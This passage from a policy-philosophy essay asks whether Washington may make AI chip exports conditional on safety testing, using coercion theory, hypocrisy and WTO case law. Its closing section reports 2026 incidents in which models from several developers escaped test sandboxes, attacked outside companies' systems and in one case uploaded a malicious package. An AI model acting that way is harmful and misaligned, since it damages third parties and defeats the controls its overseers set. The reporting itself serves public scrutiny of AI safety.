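Consent carries less weight between states. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, since staying out would do it serious harm, and that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary. A small country that can get the advanced chips it needs from only one place is in much the same position. Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an undemocratic government that systematically violates its people's rights has no legitimacy to pass on. Its signature on a chip agreement might commit the officials and companies that gave it, but would not show that its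 residents had accepted the agreement.

Even if the United States has the right to refuse to sell its chips abroad, it does not follow that it may attach any condition it likes to a sale. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime and recruiting for a trial are both legitimate, but threatening to report the crime to secure enrolment puts undue pressure on the victim.

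The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because the condition served safe travel, one of the purposes of the money. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities would meet this kind of standard, because the chips make those capabilities possible, but a requirement that the buyer's government vote with the United States at the United Nations would not.

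The phrase "refuse a sale" is also misleading, because the US government does not own the chips. Nvidia wants to sell them, the foreign company wants to buy them, and the government forbids the sale. It therefore needs a reason, which an owner who declined to sell would not.

Protecting third parties can be that reason. A model trained on American chips in Abu Dhabi could help someone start an epidemic that kills people in Lagos who had no part in the chip deal. The model's developer owes it to them to look for that danger, whether or not any government has asked. Like a gun dealer, a state that controls the chip supply also has a duty not to equip a reckless customer. This is the strongest of the three grounds because it holds even where the buyer's consent is weak. But it supports only conditions that reduce the danger, and it does not entitle Washington to decide how much danger the world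 should accept.

Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the habit of assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources to fulfil it. Assigning authority on the same basis would be just as hasty. They ask a rule-maker to justify its more controversial policies in public, give outsiders the information they need to contest them, and be able to revise its standards in response. A testing condition with published reasons and a comment period open to foreign developers would meet these demands much better than the administration's unpublished framework does.

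A rule that rests on harm to others also has implications at home, since an untested model in California endangers people in Lagos as much as one built abroad. Neglecting those implications invites an objection based on Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of *integrity*. They hold that a pattern of egregious disparity between an institution's professed goals and its performance casts serious doubt on its legitimacy, and cite evidence that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s enforced its lending terms less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. Suppose the Commerce Department justified tests abroad by the danger to humanity while the administration fought every attempt to require them at home. Outsiders would then have grounds to suspect that safety was not the real aim. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, however, an institution that lacks integrity may remain legitimate if it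 gives people important protection and the alternatives are worse.

### Is "chips only if you test" a threat?

How much a buyer's consent is worth depends partly on whether Washington is offering something or threatening to take something away. Most modern discussion of the difference goes back to "Coercion", an essay of 1969 by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing A if and only if

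1. P aims to keep Q from doing A;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. the claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do A;
6. part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose A is training a frontier model without testing it. If the Commerce Department says it will refuse chips to any buyer that does A, and a buyer tests its models to keep its supply, all six conditions hold. Read loosely, though, the conditions also hold for a baker who gives bread only to people who pay. Nozick therefore needed to distinguish threats, which normally coerce, from offers, which normally do not.

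The method compares what happens to Q if it refuses with a *baseline*, the course of events that would be normal without the proposal. If refusal leaves Q worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. "Normal" can mean what usually happens (the statistical baseline) or what morally ought to happen (the moral baseline). In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer under the statistical baseline but a threat under the moral one, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick chose between the baselines by asking which the recipient would prefer, and the slave would obviously prefer the moral one.

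Suppose a Brazilian company planning its first large data centre has quotes from Nvidia and a Chinese chip maker. Under the November rule, it needs a licence for the American chips. If Washington grants the licence only on condition that the company tests its models, refusing leaves the company without a licence, as it already was under the rule, so the statistical baseline makes this an offer. A year earlier, when the company could have bought the same chips without a licence, the same condition would have looked like a threat. A government could exploit this by banning all sales and then "offering" exceptions, so current practice is a poor baseline when the party making the proposal also controls that practice.

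The moral baseline avoids this trick, but applying it requires knowing whether the company is entitled to buy from a willing Nvidia. That depends on whether the United States may legitimately block the sale, which is the question the analysis of coercion was supposed to help answer. Kiener notes that critics of moralised theories of coercion object to this kind of circularity.

The answer hardly matters for the Brazilian company, because coercion also has a second condition. In *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for current work in the field, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that a coercive proposal must do two things. It must threaten to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and it must leave the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in. A company with a usable quote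 from another supplier has a reasonable alternative, so the American terms may irritate it but do not coerce it.

The other supplier must be a real option, however. David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that even an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. The United States is open to this objection because it restricts the machinery that Chinese firms need to make advanced chips, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching American export rules. A buyer who heeds that warning has fewer alternatives than it otherwise would.

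The harder case is a company that already runs its business on American chips. G42's data centres are full of them, its engineers write software for them, and its approval expires next April unless the bureau extends it. If Washington made renewal depend on testing and G42 refused, the company would keep the chips it has, but they would soon be outdated.

Nozick discussed a close parallel, in which a drug dealer tells a regular customer, an addict, that the price is no longer money and that the customer must beat somebody up instead. Nozick thought that this dealer threatens to withhold a supply the customer has come to count on, whereas a stranger who proposed the same bargain after the usual dealer's arrest would only be making an offer. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, disputes that the usual dealer is making a threat. If a shop that has sold bread at one price for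 a year suddenly charges much more, its customers may call that unfair, but the shop has changed the terms of its offer rather than threatened them.

The handout is right that a habit of buying creates no right to buy on the old terms. Dependence mainly affects how much notice the supplier owes. G42 knew from the published rule that its approval had an end date, so by the moral baseline it has no claim to chips after April, and a condition on renewal takes away nothing it was entitled to. Nozick's own method gives the opposite result because it uses the baseline G42 would prefer, on which supplies continue, and that is a reason to distrust the method. In criticizing a later theory that relies on preferences throughout, the encyclopedia notes that customers would also prefer free electricity, but nobody thinks the power company coerces them by cutting off those who don't pay.

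Things would be different if Washington cancelled an approval halfway through its term, or ordered Nvidia to stop supporting chips that a buyer had already paid for. The buyer would lose something it had a right to expect, and with its business at stake it would have little choice but to give in. In a roughly analogous constitutional case, *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could withhold new money from states that declined to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for the poor, but could not threaten the Medicaid money they already received. A testing condition is easier to defend if it covers future shipments and comes with long notice.

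Even a real threat can be justified. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman in the ordinary sense of the word, but does so legitimately. If an existing buyer were about to release a model that could help to spread a pathogen, threatening to cut off its supply would be a proportionate way to stop it. But Washington could then no longer argue that the buyer had freely consented to its terms, and would have to justify its demands by the need to protect the people the model endangered.

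### Who may blame

Philosophers who write about hypocrisy mostly ask when a person loses the standing to blame others. A gap between words and deeds is not enough, as Isserow and Klein point out, because people change their minds and sometimes give in to weakness. There are several rival views of what else is required.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the question in its modern form in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which opens with an Israeli ambassador's statement on BBC radio that "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". Cohen was not defending terrorism, but argued that someone who condemns an act also claims to be fit to judge it. Critics can be unfit because they have done something similar or worse, or because they share responsibility for the act itself, for instance by leaving the other side no better option. In either case the condemnation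 is out of place even if everything in it is correct.

Suppose the Commerce Secretary publicly calls an Emirati developer irresponsible for releasing a frontier model without an outside test, while the administration opposes a law that would require such tests in America. The Secretary's department has not released an untested model, so its fault is not quite the same as the developer's. The faults are much closer if the Secretary rebukes the Emirati *government* for failing to require tests, since the federal government has also failed to require them.

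Cohen's other condition is shared responsibility. By allowing the chips to be sold, the United States becomes partly responsible for whatever the buyer makes with them. This weakens its standing to judge the buyer after an accident, but gives it a better reason to insist on tests beforehand, since a party that may become an accomplice has a particular duty to prevent the harm.

Two accounts trace the fault to a denial of equality. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that everyone has an interest in being shielded from the disapproval of others, and that morality gives each person's interest the same weight. People who blame others for a fault while sparing themselves treat their own protection as more important, and so offend against the equal standing of persons. In 2018 Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller put the emphasis on the disposition to blame, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

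1. The right to blame others for breaking a norm rests on the moral equality of persons.
2. Someone who is disposed to blame others but not themselves for breaking that norm, with no difference to justify it, implicitly rejects that equality.
3. A person who rejects the basis of a right cannot claim the right.
4. So the hypocrite has no right to blame others for breaking that norm.

The argument has drawn a good deal of criticism. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this family of views against philosophers who deny that hypocrites lose their standing to blame because they reject moral equality. On this account, a government loses standing only on the norm it applies hypocritically, so one that may not scold others about testing could still scold them about chip smuggling. It also loses standing only if it really blames unequally. The administration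 has issued warnings to American developers too, and California is suing one of them. If the Secretary rebuked American and Emirati companies alike, Fritz and Miller would have little to object to, even though neither country had passed a law.

Patrick Todd argued in 2019 that critics have standing only if they are committed to the values that the wrongdoer has violated, and rejected the idea that equality is what matters. In Todd's view, hypocrites and accomplices both lack standing because their conduct shows that they do not much care about those values, so a single condition covers both of Cohen's cases. Rossi's *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* also appeals to commitment, but to explain what hypocrisy is, a question that Rossi thinks must come before any theory of standing.

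On Todd's view, the evidence about Washington is mixed. The government has secured tests and promises of audits by agreement, but has opposed binding state and federal rules. It seems somewhat committed to testing, and more firmly committed to keeping it voluntary. An official with this record could blame a foreign developer for refusing all tests, but could hardly blame a foreign government for relying on voluntary ones.

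Macalester Bell doubted in 2013 that hypocrites lose the right to blame. Blame serves many purposes, such as warning others, marking a value as important and prompting the wrongdoer to reform, and a hypocrite's blame can serve all of these. Bell agrees that hypocrisy is a fault, but holds that a critic's faults do not invalidate the criticism. If the Secretary's rebuke led an Emirati developer to withdraw a dangerous model, then on Bell's view it would be perverse to wish the Secretary had kept quiet.

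No account of what makes hypocrisy wrong is generally accepted. Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* considers four proposed explanations (deceit, a lack of seriousness about morality, a mismatch between judgement and action, and disregard for equal standing) and finds serious objections to each. Bell's view is persuasive as a warning against using a critic's faults to change the subject, but it seems too generous to the critic about how the target may respond. A government in Abu Dhabi that heard the Secretary's rebuke could reasonably answer that it does not have to take this from Washington.

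Those who give that answer also need standing. *Casting the first stone*, a reply to Cohen that borrows his title, argues that he had no standing to condemn Israel because his condemnation was ungrounded and driven by anger. A foreign government that neither has nor plans frontier rules would be in a weak position to condemn the United States for lacking them.

### "You do it too"

A charge of hypocrisy is usually true, but it is easy to overestimate what it proves. Whether a model trained in Abu Dhabi can help a novice grow a pathogen depends on the model, not on American law, so the lack of a federal testing duty in the United States cannot show that testing is unnecessary. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that it does *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

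The reply can still have some value as evidence. The US government has access to the leading developers and to classified tests, so if it doesn't require testing, it may know that the danger is small. The strength of this evidence depends on why the government doesn't require testing. The cancelled signing ceremony in May suggests worry about burdening industry more than confidence that the models are harmless, and if the government thought there was nothing to test for, it probably wouldn't have put export controls on two models in June.

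Noam Chomsky's *Who are the global terrorists?* applies the charge of hypocrisy to states, calling it a "moral truism" that a principle we apply to antagonists must apply to us as well. The United States could satisfy this truism by dropping its demand on foreign buyers or by extending the same demand to its own developers. Consistency alone does not determine which it should do, but if the reason for testing is sound, only the second course respects that reason. The charge is therefore an argument for an American testing law, and it does not excuse foreign developers from testing.

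### From blame to terms of sale

Theories of standing are about blame rather than demands, which are the subject of premise 3. The two overlap because openly blaming someone also calls for a response, such as an explanation, an apology or a change of conduct. A hypocrite who lacks the standing to blame lacks the authority to call for that response. But many demands do not involve blame. For example, a testing condition in an export licence applies to models that the buyer has yet to train, so it does not imply that anyone has done wrong.

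A landlord who smokes can let a flat on condition that the tenant does not. A lecture from this landlord on the harms of smoking would be hard to tolerate, but the clause in the lease is still valid. It rests on the tenant's agreement and the landlord's interest in the flat, neither of which depends on the landlord's own habits. If the tenant smokes anyway, a landlord who has kept to the lease is also fully entitled to complain about the broken promise.

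Chip licences work much the same way. An Emirati company that accepts a testing clause and then ignores it has broken its word, and the bureau can hold it to account without claiming to set an example. The bureau could no longer do so if it broke its own side of the bargain, for example by withholding approved chips from a buyer that had done all the required tests.

Some demands do depend on the speaker's character. Isserow and Klein describe hypocrites as people who have undermined their claim to moral authority, a status within a moral community that covers more than the right to blame. A government that asks others to trust its judgement about what is safe relies on that authority, and its conduct at home is a fair reason to doubt that it has it. If the government publishes the test, the result that would cause concern and the reasons for both, the buyer has to take much less on trust.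 A condition with published technical grounds is therefore less open to the charge of hypocrisy than an equally strict one left to an official's discretion.

The comparison with a landlord is limited because the bureau exercises public power over a trade between other parties, and must justify itself to the people it affects in a way that a private owner does not. Imposing a condition without blaming anyone also doesn't answer the separate complaint of unfair treatment.

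### Can a state be a hypocrite?

The concept of hypocrisy applies more naturally to individuals than to a state, which has ministries, courts and a legislature and replaces many of the people in charge every few years. If a later president asked foreign companies for the training reports that President Trump stopped requiring at home, the country's record would look inconsistent, but much of the inconsistency would be the kind of change of mind that Isserow and Klein excuse.

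A change of government can excuse inconsistency between administrations, but not between policies that a single administration holds at the same time. Even the first excuse is limited, because a state expects others to honour treaties they signed with its earlier governments, and it repays those governments' debts. A state that benefits from this continuity cannot reasonably disclaim all responsibility for what its earlier governments did.

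The division of powers is a better defence, but only a partial one. The Commerce Department can attach terms to a licence but cannot pass a statute, so an official who requires tests where the law allows it and regrets that Congress will not do the same at home is not a hypocrite. The president has less of an excuse, because he has opposed federal legislation. Whether California's binding duties on most of the leading developers help the defence depends on whose record is being judged. They count towards the record of the United States as a whole, but the federal executive, which makes the demands abroad, cannot take credit for them, and its opposition to state regulation counts against it.

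The theories differ in how well they apply to a government. Wallace's depends on an interest in escaping disapproval, which officials have but a department has only in a loose sense. The disposition that concerns Fritz and Miller can be inferred from whom a government rebukes and for what, and the commitment that concerns Todd can be inferred from its laws, budgets and enforcement. Buchanan and Keohane's integrity criterion compares an institution's conduct with its declared goals, which doesn't require attributing mental states to the institution. It is therefore probably the most useful form of the charge against a state. It is also the only one considered here that bears directly on the right to make the rule.

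On Todd's view, a sincere attempt to legislate should restore standing. A president who sent Congress a testing bill with penalties, used political capital to push it and lost would have shown commitment in about the only way open to a president. Fritz and Miller would presumably want the president to criticise Congress as readily as any foreign parliament, and Wallace would want the administration to accept the same criticism from abroad. Another test of sincerity, which does not depend on Congress, is whether the administration uses the powers it already has, for example by making outside tests a condition of its own purchases. A bill that a few members introduce without the president's support would do nothing for the president's standing, and a defeated bill would become a weaker excuse over time if nobody tried again.

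As of December 2026, the hypocrisy objection succeeds against an administration that opposes a federal testing statute but reproaches a foreign government for having none. It applies even more strongly if the administration reproaches that government for leaving the size of training runs unlimited, since no American law limits them either. The objection does not stop the administration from criticising a foreign developer for conduct that it also criticises in American ones, or from making testing a term of sale. If the term reduces a real danger to other people and the buyer has fair notice of it, Washington may insist on it despite its own imperfect record, and a buyer that agrees to it is obliged to carry out the tests.

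## When different rules at home and abroad are justified

A company in Abu Dhabi that agreed to test its models would have to do so, regardless of Washington's record. It could still object that a competitor in California, training an equally dangerous model on the same chips, had no such duty. This objection is about *even-handedness*, which means treating relevantly similar cases alike at home and abroad, and justifying any difference.

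A state can be sincere and still treat companies unequally. If a president honestly tried and failed to get a testing law through Congress, then had the Commerce Department write the tests into chip licences, the president would not be a hypocrite. But an Emirati company would still have to meet a requirement that its Californian rival does not. A government could also be hypocritical without treating any company unequally, if it bound nobody at home or abroad but scolded other governments for their lax laws.

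It is hard to say which cases are relevantly similar. Trade lawyers have worked on this problem for decades, because governments often give respectable reasons for rules that burden foreigners more.

### The exceptions in Article XX

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and is now part of WTO law, forbids members from treating imported goods less favourably than domestic ones. It also bans most restrictions on imports and exports other than duties. Article XX lists the exceptions, which the teaching text *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions* (2017) reproduces. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, but only if the state makes them effective "in conjunction with restrictions on domestic production or consumption".

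In 1988, a GATT panel found that paragraph (g) did not justify Canada's ban on exporting unprocessed herring and salmon. The ban was supposed to conserve the fish, but Canadian processors could still buy as much as they liked.

A measure that fits one of the paragraphs of Article XX must also satisfy the article's opening clause, called the chapeau. The state may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. The state claiming the exception bears the burden of proof.

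### Gasoline, shrimp and rare earths

The *US–Gasoline* case began with a 1993 US Environmental Protection Agency rule meant to stop petrol from becoming dirtier than it had been in 1990. American refiners could generally compare their fuel with a baseline set by their own 1990 fuel, while importers had to use a fixed statutory baseline close to the American average. If the statutory baseline was 100 units of some pollutant, and refineries in Texas and Venezuela had both produced fuel with 110 units in 1990, the Texan refinery could keep selling at 110 but the Venezuelan fuel had to come down to 100.

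Venezuela and Brazil complained. In 1996 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, accepted that the rule was meant to conserve clean air and that it satisfied the proviso in paragraph (g), because it also restricted American petrol. The tribunal called the proviso "a requirement of even-handedness". It saw no basis in the text for requiring identical treatment, but said that a state restricting only foreign goods would be practising "naked discrimination".

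The United States lost under the opening clause. It had argued that its inspectors could not easily check foreign refineries' 1990 records or enforce the rule abroad. The tribunal agreed that these difficulties were real to some degree, but faulted the United States for not properly exploring cooperation with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments, although it had agreements with other countries to help enforce its tax and antitrust laws. The tribunal also faulted it for sparing American refiners the statutory baseline because of the cost, without considering the cost to foreign refiners. The panel that first heard the case had described a fairer arrangement, in which foreign refiners would use their own baselines unless reliable data were missing, and only then would the statutory figure apply.

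*US–Shrimp* concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in trawl nets. According to the commentary *US–Shrimp*, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought the complaint, and the United States hardly disputed that it had restricted imports but relied on Article XX. American trawlers already had to fit their nets with an escape hatch for turtles, so the ban had a domestic counterpart. It failed in 1998 because of how the United States applied it. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, the United States required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. It had also negotiated seriously with some countries in its own hemisphere but not with the four complainants.

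The United States then revised its guidelines to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness, and opened talks with the Asian states. Malaysia objected that the United States should have concluded an agreement before restricting trade. The Appellate Body rejected this in 2001 because such a requirement would give every negotiating partner a veto, according to a report at the time by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy. It also refused to treat a condition as discriminatory merely because the United States had set it unilaterally. A state may therefore make access to its market depend on how foreigners behave, if it leaves them a choice of means and has tried in good faith to reach agreement.

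*China–Rare Earths* is the closest of the three to the chip trade, because it concerned exports of a scarce input whose supply one country dominated. China produced about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 elements used in weapons and clean energy equipment. Bond and Trachtman (2016) note in *China–Rare Earths* that China cut its export quotas by more than half between 2005 and 2010, and that world prices rose more than sevenfold. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained. China answered that it was conserving a resource, but the quotas had no equivalent for domestic producers. ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* identifies this as a key difficulty for China's defence.

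The Appellate Body upheld the result in 2014 but qualified its earlier statements about petrol. Bond and Trachtman explain that it found no requirement of even-handedness in paragraph (g) beyond the words about domestic restrictions. They argue that the ban on discrimination in the opening clause should ensure even-handedness instead. InforMEA's case summary, *China — Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths*, adds that the Appellate Body endorsed the panel's focus on the design and structure of the quotas. So a government's stated aim of conservation carries little weight if the measure is designed to do something else.

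The American position in that dispute is awkward for Washington today. The United States was then a buyer, and it wanted China, the dominant supplier, to restrain its own industry as well. In its written submission, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) defended the panel's even-handedness test and how the panel had applied it to China.

### Why this is only an analogy

A WTO panel is unlikely to apply paragraph (g) to a safety condition on chip sales, because chips are not an exhaustible natural resource. A government that wanted to prevent epidemics would more naturally invoke paragraph (b), which does not require domestic restrictions.

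Article XXI may also exempt chip controls from the test. It permits a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself when this applies. A panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed in 2019, holding that panels may check whether the circumstances exist. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security issues did not belong in the WTO's dispute system. Article XXI settles only whether a state has broken a trade agreement, so a foreign developer can still question whether the difference in treatment is fair.

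The three disputes suggest five questions to put to any condition that is stricter abroad:

1. Does the condition reduce the danger that the government gives as its reason?
2. Do developers at home bear a real restriction aimed at the same danger?
3. If foreign developers bear more, does some difference in their situation explain the extra burden?
4. Has the government looked for a less unequal way to deal with that difference, and counted the cost to foreigners?
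5. Can a foreign developer comply by another method that works as well?

State law matters more here than it did for the charge of hypocrisy, because an Emirati company has less to complain about if its Californian rival has a similar duty, whoever imposed it. But the division of powers is a weaker excuse here. In the petrol case, Congress had denied funding for a change to the rule, and the Appellate Body said this was irrelevant because a country is responsible for both its executive and its legislature.

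### Diversion and stolen weights

American officials most often justify strict terms abroad by citing the risk that chips will end up in China, and they have evidence for it. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports the allegation that Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose purchases preceded the November rule, funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there.

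The higher risk of chips being smuggled to China is a relevant difference between a data centre in Johor and one in Texas, though a difference of degree, since smugglers have also shipped chips to China from American soil. It supports *security commitments*, such as counting chips, identifying customers and admitting inspectors, but gives almost no support to *safety commitments*. Testing its models thoroughly does not make a Malaysian company less likely to resell its chips. Diverted chips may well be used to train models that nobody tests, but requiring honest buyers to test their models would not make smugglers' customers test theirs.

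The strength of the diversion argument also depends on the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on China, replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review. The US government can hardly treat it as a disaster if a Chinese firm gets an H200 through Malaysia when it may license the same chip to a Chinese firm directly. The government can reply that a smuggled chip comes without the conditions attached to a licensed sale, which, according to the Federal Register, include a list of remote users from China and seven other places. The diversion argument is much stronger for the newer chips that the January rule does not cover.

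A second argument is that foreign data centres protect model weights less well. If this is true of a particular site, it justifies stricter security there, because whoever steals a powerful model's weights gets its abilities without paying for its training. But protection varies more by company than by country. An Emirati operator that spends heavily on guards, encryption and staff vetting may protect weights better than an American start-up. A condition requiring every site that holds weights to meet the same security standard would address the danger without assuming that foreign sites are less secure.

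Washington has also weakened this argument. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights. The removal changed little in practice because the bureau had never enforced that control. But after dropping its control on sending weights abroad, the administration would find it hard to justify its other demands by citing poor protection there.

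The risk of theft gives some support to one kind of safety commitment, testing models for dangerous capabilities. Nobody can decide how well to guard a model without knowing what it can do, so testing its hacking skill or knowledge of pathogens helps set the right level of protection. This would justify earlier or more frequent tests at a poorly protected site, whether in Arizona or Abu Dhabi, but not a limit on how large a model a well-protected foreign company may train.

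### Investigators and the reach of the law

American investigators can subpoena a company in San Francisco, search its offices with a warrant and question its staff, but in Kuala Lumpur they need the Malaysian government's help. Unlike diversion and theft, this difference affects safety as directly as security. If officials cannot find out after an accident what a developer knew, they have reason to ask for more information beforehand, through regular reports, preserved test records or a right to visit.

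The United States made much the same argument about foreign refineries and lost, so the fourth question matters a good deal. A government that relies on lack of access should first have tried to get it. Southeast Asian governments already cooperate considerably on chips. Besides the Indonesian raid, Ang reports that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country, and that a Thai vice-minister promised to scrutinise data centres more closely. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Singapore's own investigation into Megaspeed was continuing in mid-November. None of these governments has shown that it would help with a model that misbehaved, but there is no sign that Washington has asked.

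Export law already contains a fairer model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a 2022 rule that lets the United States tighten restrictions on companies when their government prevents American officials from checking how they use the goods. The stricter treatment comes after a refusal, much as the petrol panel would have kept the statutory baseline for cases where data were missing. A safety condition could work the same way. Developers whose governments agreed to joint investigations would file the ordinary reports, and other developers would have to file more.

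If California is right that OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas contained little information, the difference in access is also smaller than it looks. A foreign buyer that had agreed to inspections as a condition of buying chips might give American officials more information than a reluctant developer at home.

The most promising justification is that American developers already answer to American law. A licence condition abroad might then only match a duty that already exists at home in another form. The Appellate Body's refusal to require identical treatment supports this, since a contract term and a statute can impose the same duty. The federal government has many such tools for security. A person in Texas who ships restricted chips to China without a licence commits a crime, so a clause that forbids an Emirati buyer to do the same holds the buyer to a rule that already binds Texans.

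The argument justifies safety demands on foreign developers only as far as domestic tools match them. It would justify requiring foreign developers to do what California already requires of large ones. It would not justify mandatory tests by CAISI, because American companies can still decline them, although the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June suggests that refusing could harm them. A limit on the size of training runs that applied only to foreigners would be plain discrimination under the reasoning of the petrol case, unless Washington could name a danger that arises only abroad.

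Foreign developers may also have duties at home, so the fifth question applies. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on its market to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A French company that has done this could fairly ask Washington to accept the results, just as the United States accepted foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness under its revised turtle rules. If the bureau insisted on its own form of test and could not say what the French company's tests had missed, it would repeat the mistake identified in the 1998 turtle ruling.

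### The exclusion for American companies

The November 2026 rule, now in force, treats American and foreign companies unequally. It exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States from the licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires in Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion. If two identical data centres in Johor differed only in whether they had an American parent, only the one without would need a licence.

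The exclusion does not exempt American companies from the separate control on renting computing power to Chinese customers, which applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A foreign company that needs a licence can also argue its own case to the bureau, whereas the petrol rule did not let foreign refiners use their own data.

Ownership partly explains the difference. If chips disappear from Google's data centre in Malaysia, American prosecutors can go after the parent company, its managers and its money. Google also has far more to lose than a new firm with few assets in the United States. This is the argument from legal reach, and it is strongest here because the danger is diversion.

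But the rule restricts some low-risk companies and exempts some riskier ones. A Japanese or Dutch company with a clean record and large American operations also has much to lose, and its home government may cooperate closely with Washington, yet it needs a licence to equip a site in Thailand. An American company set up last year with a handful of employees needs none. The location of a company's headquarters can be a rough sign of risk, but the bureau has better ones, such as the company's record, its assets within reach of American courts and its willingness to admit inspectors. The Commerce Department has already approved sales to G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia by name, so the bureau can evidently judge foreign buyers individually. An exclusion open to any company that met published criteria would catch most of the same risk and treat similar companies more consistently.

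The rule also invites suspicion because it gives American cloud companies quicker access to chips in five growing markets. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security announces a commitment to the worldwide adoption of American technology alongside the aim of protecting national security. That does not prove the exclusion is protectionist, since a measure can serve two purposes. Under the reasoning of the petrol case, the bureau would have to show that it considered how delay would burden foreign operators as well as American ones. It can still do so, because the rule is interim and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

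Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that the country would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said it would not accept similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. The American condition concerns chip production and does not appear in the bureau's summary of the November rule, but the two place the burden differently. Anwar accepts that Washington may burden its own companies in Malaysia, while the November rule relieves those companies and burdens the others.

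For now, the exclusion creates a double standard only in security, because the licences carry no published safety terms. If the bureau added such terms, the double standard would extend to safety. A Malaysian developer would have to test its models to get chips, while an American developer next door would not, because it needs no licence. California's law would close part of this gap, since the large developers it covers must file reports wherever their computers are. The bureau could close more of it by making the exclusion conditional on the same tests.

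### The test incidents of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 make it hard to rely on the assumption that American developers are careful and foreign ones may not be. This unspoken assumption can make stricter terms abroad seem natural.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models themselves, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found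 no attempt to conceal what they did. British government testers separately reported another incident.

Other developers had similar failures. Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Including OpenAI, whose agents' attack on Hugging Face led to the Californian lawsuit, four leading American developers have had models attack outsiders during tests.

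These cases show that serious failures of control also happen at American companies, even those with large safety teams and long experience. In Anthropic's case, they began with an ordinary mistake in setting up a test. Being based in the United States therefore does not make a safety duty unnecessary. The incidents also weaken the argument that existing domestic law is sufficient. California's statute probably did not require Anthropic, Meta or Google to report any of these intrusions, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If the companies had stayed silent, the public might have learned of the intrusions only from the victims.

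They do not show that American developers are more dangerous than foreign ones, or equally so. The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported incidents = tests run × failure rate × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose a Californian developer runs 1,000 tests, loses control in four, and notices and discloses all four. A developer abroad runs 100 tests, loses control in three, and discloses none. The Californian company looks worse, although its failure rate is 0.4 per cent and the other's is 3 per cent. American companies probably run more hacking tests than most, on more capable models, and some have been fairly open about the results. A developer elsewhere that reports no accidents may have had none, or may never have looked for any.

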